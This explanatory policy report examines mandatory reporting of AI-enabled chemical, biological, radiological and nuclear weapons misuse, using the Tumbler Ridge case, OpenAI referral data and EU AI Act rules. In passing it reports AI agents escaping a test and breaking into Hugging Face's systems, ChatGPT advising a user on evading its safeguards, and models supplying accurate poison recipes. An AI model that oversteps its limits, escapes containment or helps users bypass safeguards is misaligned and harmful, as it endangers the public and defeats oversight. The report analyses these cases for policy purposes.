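# Mandatory reporting of AI weapons-misuse incidents and attempts to national authorities

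## What would be reported, by whom and to whom?

Mandatory reporting of AI weapons misuse legally requires companies that build AI models to tell a government about certain dangers involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The danger may be an attack that has already happened, a model that could help someone carry one out, or a person who has asked a model for that help. No US federal statute requires AI companies to report questions about weapons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed reporting laws, but these mostly concern harm that has already occurred.

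Such laws usually bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Moran introduced in June 2026, would instead have the Secretary of Commerce designate models, largely by what they can do.

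Both texts also define model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on machines where the developer cannot monitor use or ban users. The same is true of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, so a reporting duty on developers will never cover every user.

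*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into four parts: a body that receives the report, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. The survey found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of serious incident reporting, but only three state both a time limit and a consequence. Most of the dispute over reporting weapons misuse is about the trigger, because it determines what kind of report a government gets.

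### Three kinds of report

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as reactive and mostly one-way: a company notifies a designated authority when an event meets a definition. When people have died, the authority usually knows about the deaths already, but not what caused them. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticize the American state laws because a report required only after mass casualties or enormous damage adds little to what the government and the public can already see.

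A developer would file a capability report when its own tests show that a model could give someone real help with a weapon (known as "uplift"), so the government would learn of the danger before anyone had tried to use the model this way. American policy has not required such reports. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that companies never had to report the emergence of particular capabilities, even while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force. The paper, which concerns a government-run project, argues that the threshold for reporting a capability should be below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to private developers, because a warning that arrives once the risk is unacceptable leaves no time to act on it.

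The third kind concerns a person. An attempt is a user's effort to get a model's help with a weapon, whether the model refuses or answers. Reporting it alerts the authority that somebody may be looking for a way to kill people. However, chemists, novelists and hired safety testers can ask much the same questions as a poisoner, and it is often impossible to tell from the chat alone who is asking. Under an incident law, a refused attempt would not be reported because the safeguard held and nobody got hurt, even though the person is still out there.

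One conversation can produce all three. If a model gives a user a workable method, the conversation is an attempt, and it also gives the developer some evidence about what the model can do. If the user then acts on the answer, there is also an incident.

### From a flagged conversation to a foreign police force

Suppose a user in Canada spends several evenings asking an American company's model for help with a chemical weapon. Software would detect this first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan content and behavior for signs of a policy violation and flag the account. OpenAI sets how sensitive those systems are. A trained reviewer then reads the conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, find a violation that warrants a ban, or escalate the case. Staff investigate a small share of cases further, assessing the risk against structured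 criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

So far every decision belongs to the company, which also wrote the criteria. Those criteria can determine whether police are told about a user, as a case involving a shooting rather than a CBRN weapon shows. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations of a user in British Columbia several times, and employees debated whether to tell Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account and told no one. The following February the user killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning, but that it would refer the same account today under criteria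 it had since loosened.

Mandatory reporting would shift some of these decisions to officials. In California, the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports, and either it or the attorney general may forward them to the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Commerce would receive the report and could share it with police and intelligence agencies. Both texts allow officials to share reports but do not require it.

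The last step is the least developed. An American official who holds the report would have to decide whether to send it to Ottawa, and Canadian police would then decide whether to visit the user. (Whether UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, could require such a warning is a separate question.) After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI instead asked the provincial government for contact details for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and a provincial official made the connection, Global News reported. The company has hundreds of millions of users but apparently had no direct line to Canada's national police. O'Leary promised to set one up.

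What a report should include also depends on who receives it. A regulator wants to know which model was involved, which safeguard failed, and whether the same failure is occurring elsewhere, and it can learn this without knowing who the user was. The California form, in AGORA's text, doesn't require a name. It has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

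Police can do very little with a report that lacks an identity, a location or some idea of how soon the person might act. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an October 2026 case in which a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas. Companies refer named users to police fairly often. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

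An intelligence agency would use the material in a third way, by matching fragments that are too little for an arrest to a chemical purchase or a known network. It would therefore want technical traces and links between accounts, even where no crime is yet evident. The U.S. House of Representatives bill leans toward this use, since it would require reports to include any "known or suspected threat actor" along with the method of attack and the safeguard that failed.

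Reports that name users raise legal problems that descriptions of events mostly avoid. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) explains that American law generally prevents technology companies from revealing users' conversations unless a judge approves or there is an emergency, such as a threat of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, which would suit a regulator well but give the police nothing to act on.

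### The case for compulsion

Advocates of a legal duty to report begin with the fact that developers hold conversations and test results that governments do not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped Senate Bill 53, presents incident reporting as a way to reduce this imbalance. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own, built partly on an unreleased model, and that they had escaped from a test. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to disclose any of this. According to an announcement of the federal bill on Capitol Releases, the country has had no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong.

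A company also has only partial information. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* observes that at Tumbler Ridge the police had made several mental-health calls to the attacker's home and had once seized guns from the household, while OpenAI knew only what appeared in the chat. Because the police already knew about the attacker, it is less plausible that one more report would have stopped the attack. This objection to reporting is much weaker for CBRN weapons, because someone quietly researching a toxin may have given the police no reason to visit.

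Companies may not report the dangers they find. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a laboratory that discovered a dangerous capability would tell the public, tell the government in confidence, or quietly patch the model before release. They proposed a voluntary reporting hub, at a cost of $10–25 million a year, believing that confidentiality and public trust would encourage companies to report. Companies have since reported some cases, as the referrals to police show. But according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked for such recipes but did not report any of it to the authorities.

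Companies have reasons not to report. A report can lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity, and Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, firms that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that withhold it. Even when companies act in good faith, without a law, whether a government hears about a dangerous user depends on the current wording of an internal policy. OpenAI changed its reporting criteria between June 2025 and February 2026, which reversed the outcome on identical facts. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues that a legal duty to protect or warn would also help companies by clarifying their liability.

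The remaining argument is that a banned user can open another account or, just as easily, switch to a rival service. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of malicious users who appeared to use several companies' models. Each company may then see only a harmless-looking part of a plan.

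Companies could in principle warn one another, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025. It covers model flaws, threats of unauthorized access or manipulation, and dangerous capabilities. A user who asks for help making a nerve agent, is refused and leaves does not clearly fit any of these categories. A public authority that received reports from every company could connect related attempts, but only if the law required companies to report attempts.

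The Frontier Model Forum opposes extending the duty that far. It thinks near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and other early signs should generally be reported voluntarily. It argues that broad triggers would bury important reports under trivial ones, and that companies would share less with one another if sharing could create a legal obligation. It also warns in the brief that requiring reports does not create the capacity to respond to them. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, but its objection has force for attempts, which are numerous and ambiguous. It has much less force for a stolen model or an alarming test result, which should be rare and which a developer can describe without guessing at anyone's intentions.

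### Five test cases

The following hypothetical cases differ in who did what and whether anyone was harmed. Readers can check any law or proposal against them.

1. **The refused user.** A user repeatedly asks a model for help with a nerve agent. The model refuses every time, and the developer bans the account. This is a pure attempt. The safeguards worked, so a regulator has little to learn from it, while the police might very much want the name.

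2. **The late discovery.** A user asks for help with a weapon and gets a usable answer. The developer finds the conversation weeks later and knows of no harm. Here the attempt comes with a failed safeguard, and the company would have to report its own mistake. A reporting window that runs from the answer will have closed before anyone noticed, so the law has to start the clock at discovery.

3. **The alarming test.** A developer's own test shows that an unreleased model would help novices make a biological weapon. There is no suspect to name and no event outside the laboratory, only a capability. Something close to this has happened: The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) recounts how David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before release, received guidance on planning a massacre.

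4. **The stolen weights.** Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and no harm has followed yet. This is an incident in the sense of a security failure. It also ends the developer's ability to report anything later, since the thieves can run the model out of its sight. A report is worth most in the first days, while investigators might still trace the copy.

5. **The attack.** Three people die in an attack that the killer planned with a model's help. The police know about the deaths within hours. They may not know that a model played any part, and the developer may not know that its user was the killer, so each holds half of the report. If the attack took place abroad, the two halves are also in different countries.

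## What do AI companies detect and report today?

Developers can report only the users they notice. They built their detection systems to enforce their own usage policies, which prohibit many things besides planning an attack. Much of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, which has had to explain its actions to Canadian ministers and in court since the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

### How a company notices a user

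OpenAI named four kinds of tool in its April 2026 account of its safeguards. Blocklists and hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) can find only what is already on a list. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, can also catch new wording but make more mistakes. Reasoning models can read a long exchange and judge where it is heading, but they need more computing power for each conversation.

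Reviewers see the user's behavior over time as well as the flagged conversation, which matters a great deal for CBRN weapons. A question about a toxin that looks like homework on its own looks much worse as part of a month of questions that drift from how the toxin works toward how to get it unnoticed. Even then, the user may have a harmless reason, such as writing a thriller.

When a reviewer finds a serious enough violation, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most cases end there. OpenAI says that a ban makes clear to users that they have crossed a line, so a user who really was trying to make a weapon learns that somebody noticed, even though nobody has told the police.

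### What the systems miss

None of these tools cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, describes two techniques that widen this gap. Distillation trains a cheaper model on a frontier model's answers, and developers often release the result with open weights. Other methods remove a model's tendency to refuse, so anyone running the altered copy can extract any information it contains. Pearl adds that defenses against such tampering are also improving.

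Hosted services have a different weakness in that they may not keep the evidence. A service that stores no conversations can still block a message as it arrives, but its staff have no record of earlier messages to review or give to the police. Companies that do store conversations may delete them. In its published rules for government requests, OpenAI (2026) does not promise to keep records unless an agency asks it to. A valid request preserves the data for 90 days, and the agency can ask for 90 more. If a company discovers a dangerous exchange weeks late, as in the second test case above, part of the record may already be gone.

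Some dangerous questions also look harmless. Pearl recounts a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack. A weapons classifier has no reason to flag a question about motorcycles. (Pearl observes that a decent book on off-road riding would probably have helped them just as much.)

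Other users disguise what they want. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups use every major chatbot and bypass safeguards when they need to.

### The poison and bioweapon queries

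In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. Its sources included researchers who study biological weapons and current and former employees of the major AI companies. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons. According to Pearl's summary of the investigation, biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate." ChatGPT's instructions were simple enough for a high-school student to follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

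Monitoring therefore worked in these cases even where refusal failed. The two are separate layers, so a user who talks a model into answering may still be detected by the software that monitors conversations. OpenAI found and banned the users but took no further action.

The company also had some warning that this might happen. According to The Decoder's account of the same investigation, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that fall. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because refusals would hinder health researchers. There may have been good reasons to lower the rating, and a duty to file capability reports would have given a government the chance to ask for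 them.

OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said it refers such queries to the police when it considers them a credible real-world danger. If both this statement and the Journal's report that the authorities heard nothing are right, OpenAI concluded that none of these hundreds of people was a credible danger.

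That conclusion could be correct. Plenty of people are curious about poisons, and hundreds of users out of hundreds of millions is on the order of one in a million. Pearl thinks the Journal strongly implies that these were ordinary users rather than hired testers. But the published accounts don't show how many were students or novelists, how many had a victim in mind, or how many got a complete answer. The period is also unclear, since Pearl places the queries in the summer of 2025 and The Decoder has them running from that summer onward. Neither mentions a user who went on to make or use a poison.

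OpenAI could not have determined these users' intent by itself, because it could no longer observe them after banning them. The police could have checked for a purchase, a threat or a grudge, but they never had the names. Some of the uncertainty about how dangerous these users were therefore comes from the decision not to report them.

### Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge case involved guns, so it is an imperfect guide to CBRN weapons. But it is still the best-documented example of a company flagging someone who went on to kill and deciding not to refer them to the authorities.

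Over several days in June 2025, the future attacker described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. After the system flagged the account, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees debated the case, and management decided against a referral, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but took no further action because it had not seen "credible and imminent planning," O'Leary told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon.

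The killings took place on February 10, 2026, when the attacker was 18. The attacker killed their mother and stepbrother, then five students and an educational assistant at the local school, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. The attacker died by suicide at the school.

OpenAI staff met with the provincial government the next day to discuss opening the company's first Canadian office. Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* reports that, according to the province, nobody at OpenAI told it about potential evidence in the case. The people in the meeting may not have known about the account. OpenAI asked for a police contact on February 12, the day after the meeting.

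Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's senior staff to a meeting later that month. Solomon said he was disappointed that the company had brought no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not make them quickly. O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting.

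In the letter, O'Leary described a looser test for referral. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will treat the risk as imminent and credible, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Besides the direct police contact, O'Leary promised periodic reviews of how sensitive the automated systems are and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI's existing system for catching such users had missed the attacker's second account.

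The timing of the looser test is the most troubling detail in the letter. OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria with outside experts "several months ago," well before the ministers complained and probably before the shooting. The letter did not mention any search of accounts the company had already banned. If the new criteria were in force by January and OpenAI had applied them to its old cases, the police might have had the name before the attack. In March, Solomon asked for such a search. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister wanted OpenAI to reassess whether anything it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the national police. Lawmakers who lower a reporting threshold will also have to decide whether companies must recheck old cases.

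In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient." He had already asked for a national threshold at which AI companies must report a flagged user. No such threshold existed in 2025, and Global News noted that Canada's privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behavior to the police.

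Since then OpenAI has resisted handing over records of the case. In October 2026 it went to the British Columbia Supreme Court over an investigation by the province's privacy commissioner. *OpenAI asks court to quash B.C. privacy commissioner’s Tumbler Ridge investigation* (Holliday, 2026) describes an attempt to end the investigation, while *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes a challenge to an order for documents.

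In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games. British Columbia's attorney general had already reacted to newly reported details of the attacker's chats about guns (The Canadian Press, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*). OpenAI has since lost its bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News.

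OpenAI may have good legal grounds for each of these positions, and it owes its users some privacy. But the public has learned what the company saw in June 2025 mostly from journalists and lawsuits. If OpenAI had filed a report at the time, an authority would have had at least a summary of that information.

### Why the threshold fits shootings better than poisons

OpenAI's test has two parts. A risk is credible if the person seems serious and could act, and imminent if the person might act soon. Both parts make sense for a company worried about sending police to innocent people's homes.

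According to Wilkins, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. The sheriff said the woman had admitted to using Claude like a diary. She is charged with making a written threat of violence, and the chat itself could provide most of the evidence.

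Someone learning to make a toxin may work for months, and for most of that time no attack is imminent. Their questions are technical and don't need to mention a victim. A patient, careful poisoner would therefore look less urgent to a reviewer than an angry person who names a sheriff's office but never intends to go there. OpenAI's looser criteria help somewhat because reviewers no longer have to find a stated target, but they still have to conclude that an attack is imminent.

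This probably explains much of why the Journal did not find that OpenAI had reported any of the hundreds of weapons queries, while the company steadily referred cases involving other violence. The comparison isn't exact, because at least some of the weapons queries date from 2025, before OpenAI had finished revising its criteria, and the company might refer more of them now. A threshold for CBRN weapons would work better if it were based on how serious the weapon is and how far the user has progressed, rather than on imminence.

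### How many users do companies refer?

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter, but it did not say how many involved weapons, including CBRN weapons. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown of the figure. According to Rijo, OpenAI also did not disclose which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or the total for any earlier quarter. Without an earlier total, nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals.

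OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, according to Rijo, was about a farmer in Brazil. The authorities alleged that for two months he had used ChatGPT to talk about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI gave the information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

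The Brazilian case shows that a warning can cross a border without a treaty requiring it, if each body along the way chooses to pass it on. It also raises the question of what a referral should contain, because the farmer's lawyer, who denies that his client is guilty, complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed and left out ChatGPT's replies. In a weapons case the replies, which could embarrass the company, would matter even more because they determine whether the user now has a workable method.

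OpenAI announced new safeguards in the same post. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, says ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. It will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even when the question looks harmless, and it will be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence. These measures may prevent some harm, but they don't send any information to a government.

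OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of banned accounts. A count of CBRN cases would be easy to add and would not identify anyone.

Police can also request data from the company about someone they already suspect. Unlike referrals, in which the company reports its own suspicions to the police, these government requests don't help to find people whom nobody suspects yet. OpenAI requires agencies to identify the account they are asking about. An agency outside the United States may have to go through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state asks another to obtain evidence for it. In an emergency the agency needs no court order, but it has to explain how the data would prevent the harm.

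The number of requests is growing quickly. The table combines OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 with the newer counts in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Type of government request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name and payment data | 224 (OpenAI disclosed data in 146) | 620 |
| Content, such as the text of conversations | 75 (disclosed in 62) | 146 |
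| Emergency | 10 (disclosed in 1) | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794, which works out to about 400 per quarter in the first half of 2026. If that pace continued into the summer, OpenAI contacted the police about half as often as governments contacted it. The table leaves out national security requests, which US law allows companies to publish only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

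Emergency requests are the closest equivalent to a referral, since both concern a danger to life. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten it received in late 2025. The published figures don't explain why it disclosed nothing in the other nine, and some of the requests may have been badly drafted or about people who turned out not to be users. But a company this cautious when police assert an emergency is unlikely to volunteer names on weaker evidence of its own.

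According to the same OpenAI page, the company sent 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its police referrals in the third quarter. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and software can often recognize a known image without anyone having to guess a user's intent. No such requirement covers questions about weapons, and assessing them does involve guessing intent. A law could require companies to report these questions, but they would still have to guess what the user intends.

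### Pressure from prosecutors

On December 3, 2026, the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and several other companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 prosecutors signed the letters. They complained that many AI companies continually fail to flag or end conversations with clear warning signs, or to alert the police to significant risks. They asked companies to have humans review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.

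The prosecutors also objected that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI does make referrals, as its own figures show, but no outside body can make it follow its criteria. Anthropic likewise made its own decision in Florida.

The prosecutors named both mental health teams and the police as recipients. Mental health teams are a useful addition when a user in distress talks about a gun, but the police would be the better recipient for a report about someone calmly working out how to produce a nerve agent. The letters can't do much about downloaded copies of models whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek's.

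## What must be reported under the EU AI Act?

In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to AI sold for sensitive jobs such as hiring or policing, and Article 55 to the most capable general-purpose models. Both use the same definition of a "serious incident," but a developer whose chatbot helps someone make a weapon would almost always come under Article 55.

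### Which companies report, and to whom

The Act classes most "high-risk" systems by their use. Annex III lists uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, while Annex I covers AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that providers of these systems report serious incidents under Article 73 to national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale.

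Someone who asks ChatGPT about nerve agents isn't using it for any of the listed purposes. Article 73 could apply if an attacker tampered with an AI system that controls a city's water supply, but the maker of that system would have to report it, and the chatbot's developer would have no duty under this article.

Article 73 also has little practical effect yet, because it should bind almost nobody until the Act's high-risk rules apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as Article 73's starting date. But Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the EU's official database also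 lists it as in force (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, which moves their start dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

According to the same guide, the regulation rolled back nothing already in force, so Article 55, which took effect in August 2025, still applies. It requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. Article 55 does not require them to report anything to the police.

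This duty covers models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risk includes foreseeable effects on public health and public security that can spread at scale. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, include the risk that a model makes CBRN weapons easier to develop or use. So Article 55 is meant to address weapons misuse, among other dangers, although its reporting clause is narrower.

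The Act applies to general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 only from August 2027, according to the European Commission's FAQ. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that cut-off and later lowered the model's internal risk rating.

### Can a user's crime be a "serious incident"?

Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident has occurred when an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system has led, "directly or indirectly," to one of these harms:

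- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A CBRN attack that killed someone would clearly satisfy the first item. Whether the death would come from an "incident or malfunctioning" of the AI system is less obvious, since a person decided to kill and the software may have worked as its developer intended.

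If a user tricks a model into explaining how to make a toxin, that can easily be called a malfunction, because the developer meant the model to refuse. The questions about jumping motorcycles that members of Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot are harder to classify. No developer would want a model to refuse them, so nothing malfunctioned, and whether the case must be reported depends on the word "incident," which the definition doesn't explain. DLA Piper notes that companies have criticized the definition for vague and undefined terms. Still, "incident" must cover something that "malfunctioning" does not, or there would be no reason to include both words.

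The word "indirectly" also favors a broad reading. A chatbot can hardly kill anyone except through what a person does after reading its answer, so the word would add very little if it didn't cover deliberate crimes by users. The better reading is that harm by a user with a model's help can be a serious incident. No court has settled the point, though, and a company that didn't want to report could argue that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between the chatbot and the death.

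It is also unclear how much a model must have contributed to an incident for the developer to have to report it. Under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, the reporting period begins once the provider finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The guidance concerns high-risk systems, but the code of practice for general-purpose models uses a similar test. A developer that found a working recipe in a poisoner's chat history would therefore have to report the incident without waiting for a trial to establish whether the poisoner had followed the recipe. If the history contained only what any toxicology textbook explains, the developer could reasonably doubt that its model had led to the poisoning.

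Under Article 3(49), a serious incident requires harm that has already happened, whatever the standard of causation. If police arrest someone the night before a planned poisoning, no serious incident has occurred, even if a chatbot supplied the complete method.

The definition also refers to an AI "system," while Article 55 binds the provider of a "model." According to the Commission, a model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. OpenAI supplies both the model and the system for ChatGPT, so the difference matters little there. But when another company builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model, OpenAI has the duty to report even though the other company may hold the conversations.

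### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't set a deadline in days. Specific deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission and that companies could sign from the summer of 2025. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter sets out when a signatory must send its first report.

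| Result of the model's involvement | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach relating to the model, including theft of its weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. This suits weapons cases, because a developer may find the conversation only after news of an attack. But it also gives more time to a company that makes little effort to look for incidents. To counter this, the Code has signatories review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and help users and other companies report incidents.

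Ten days is a long time to wait for a report after a chemical or biological attack. Investigators would want the chat history within hours, because the attacker may have more of the substance, or people may be carrying an infection without knowing it. The reporting windows are outer limits, so a company can and should report sooner. But they were evidently designed to help a regulator understand a failure, and police trying to prevent a second attack would need reports faster.

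The first report has to include the following, as far as the company knows it:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved, and the available evidence of its part
- what the company has done or plans to do
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. By then it should have added a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed. The inclusion of bypassed safeguards is good evidence that the drafters had misuse in mind, because mostly malicious users bypass them.

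Commitment 9 requires signatories to report information about inputs but not the user's name, so the AI Office could receive much of what a poisoner typed without learning who typed it. Signatories must also keep the documentation they gather about an incident for at least five years. This rule doesn't require them to store everyone's conversations, so the problem of deleted chats remains.

The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the form's fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, and a company can use the form to show that it complies with Article 55. The Commission had issued a separate template for high-risk systems with its draft guidance in September. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as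 act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets in the information they receive.

The assurance about wrongdoing could encourage companies to report doubtful cases. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that without it, a provider facing an ambiguous event has an obvious incentive to classify the event as below the reporting threshold. But the assurance can do little to prevent bad publicity or to stop a victim's lawyer from seeking the root-cause analysis.

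Hennis, a compliance consultant, also points to near misses, which the Code mentions but the Act does not. If near misses suggest that a model's risks have become unacceptable, a signatory must reassess its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages those risks. Near misses can also require the signatory to update its Model Report, the safety file it gives the AI Office for each model it releases. The AI Office may therefore learn about some events that hurt nobody, but as evidence about the model, perhaps months later and in aggregate, because there is no deadline for reporting the near miss itself.

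### Companies that have not signed

Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but remained subject to the Act. A company that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance," which the Commission assesses.

This may make little difference when the incident is a death. A non-signatory that took two months to report one would struggle to show that it had reported without undue delay, because its competitors had promised to report deaths within ten days.

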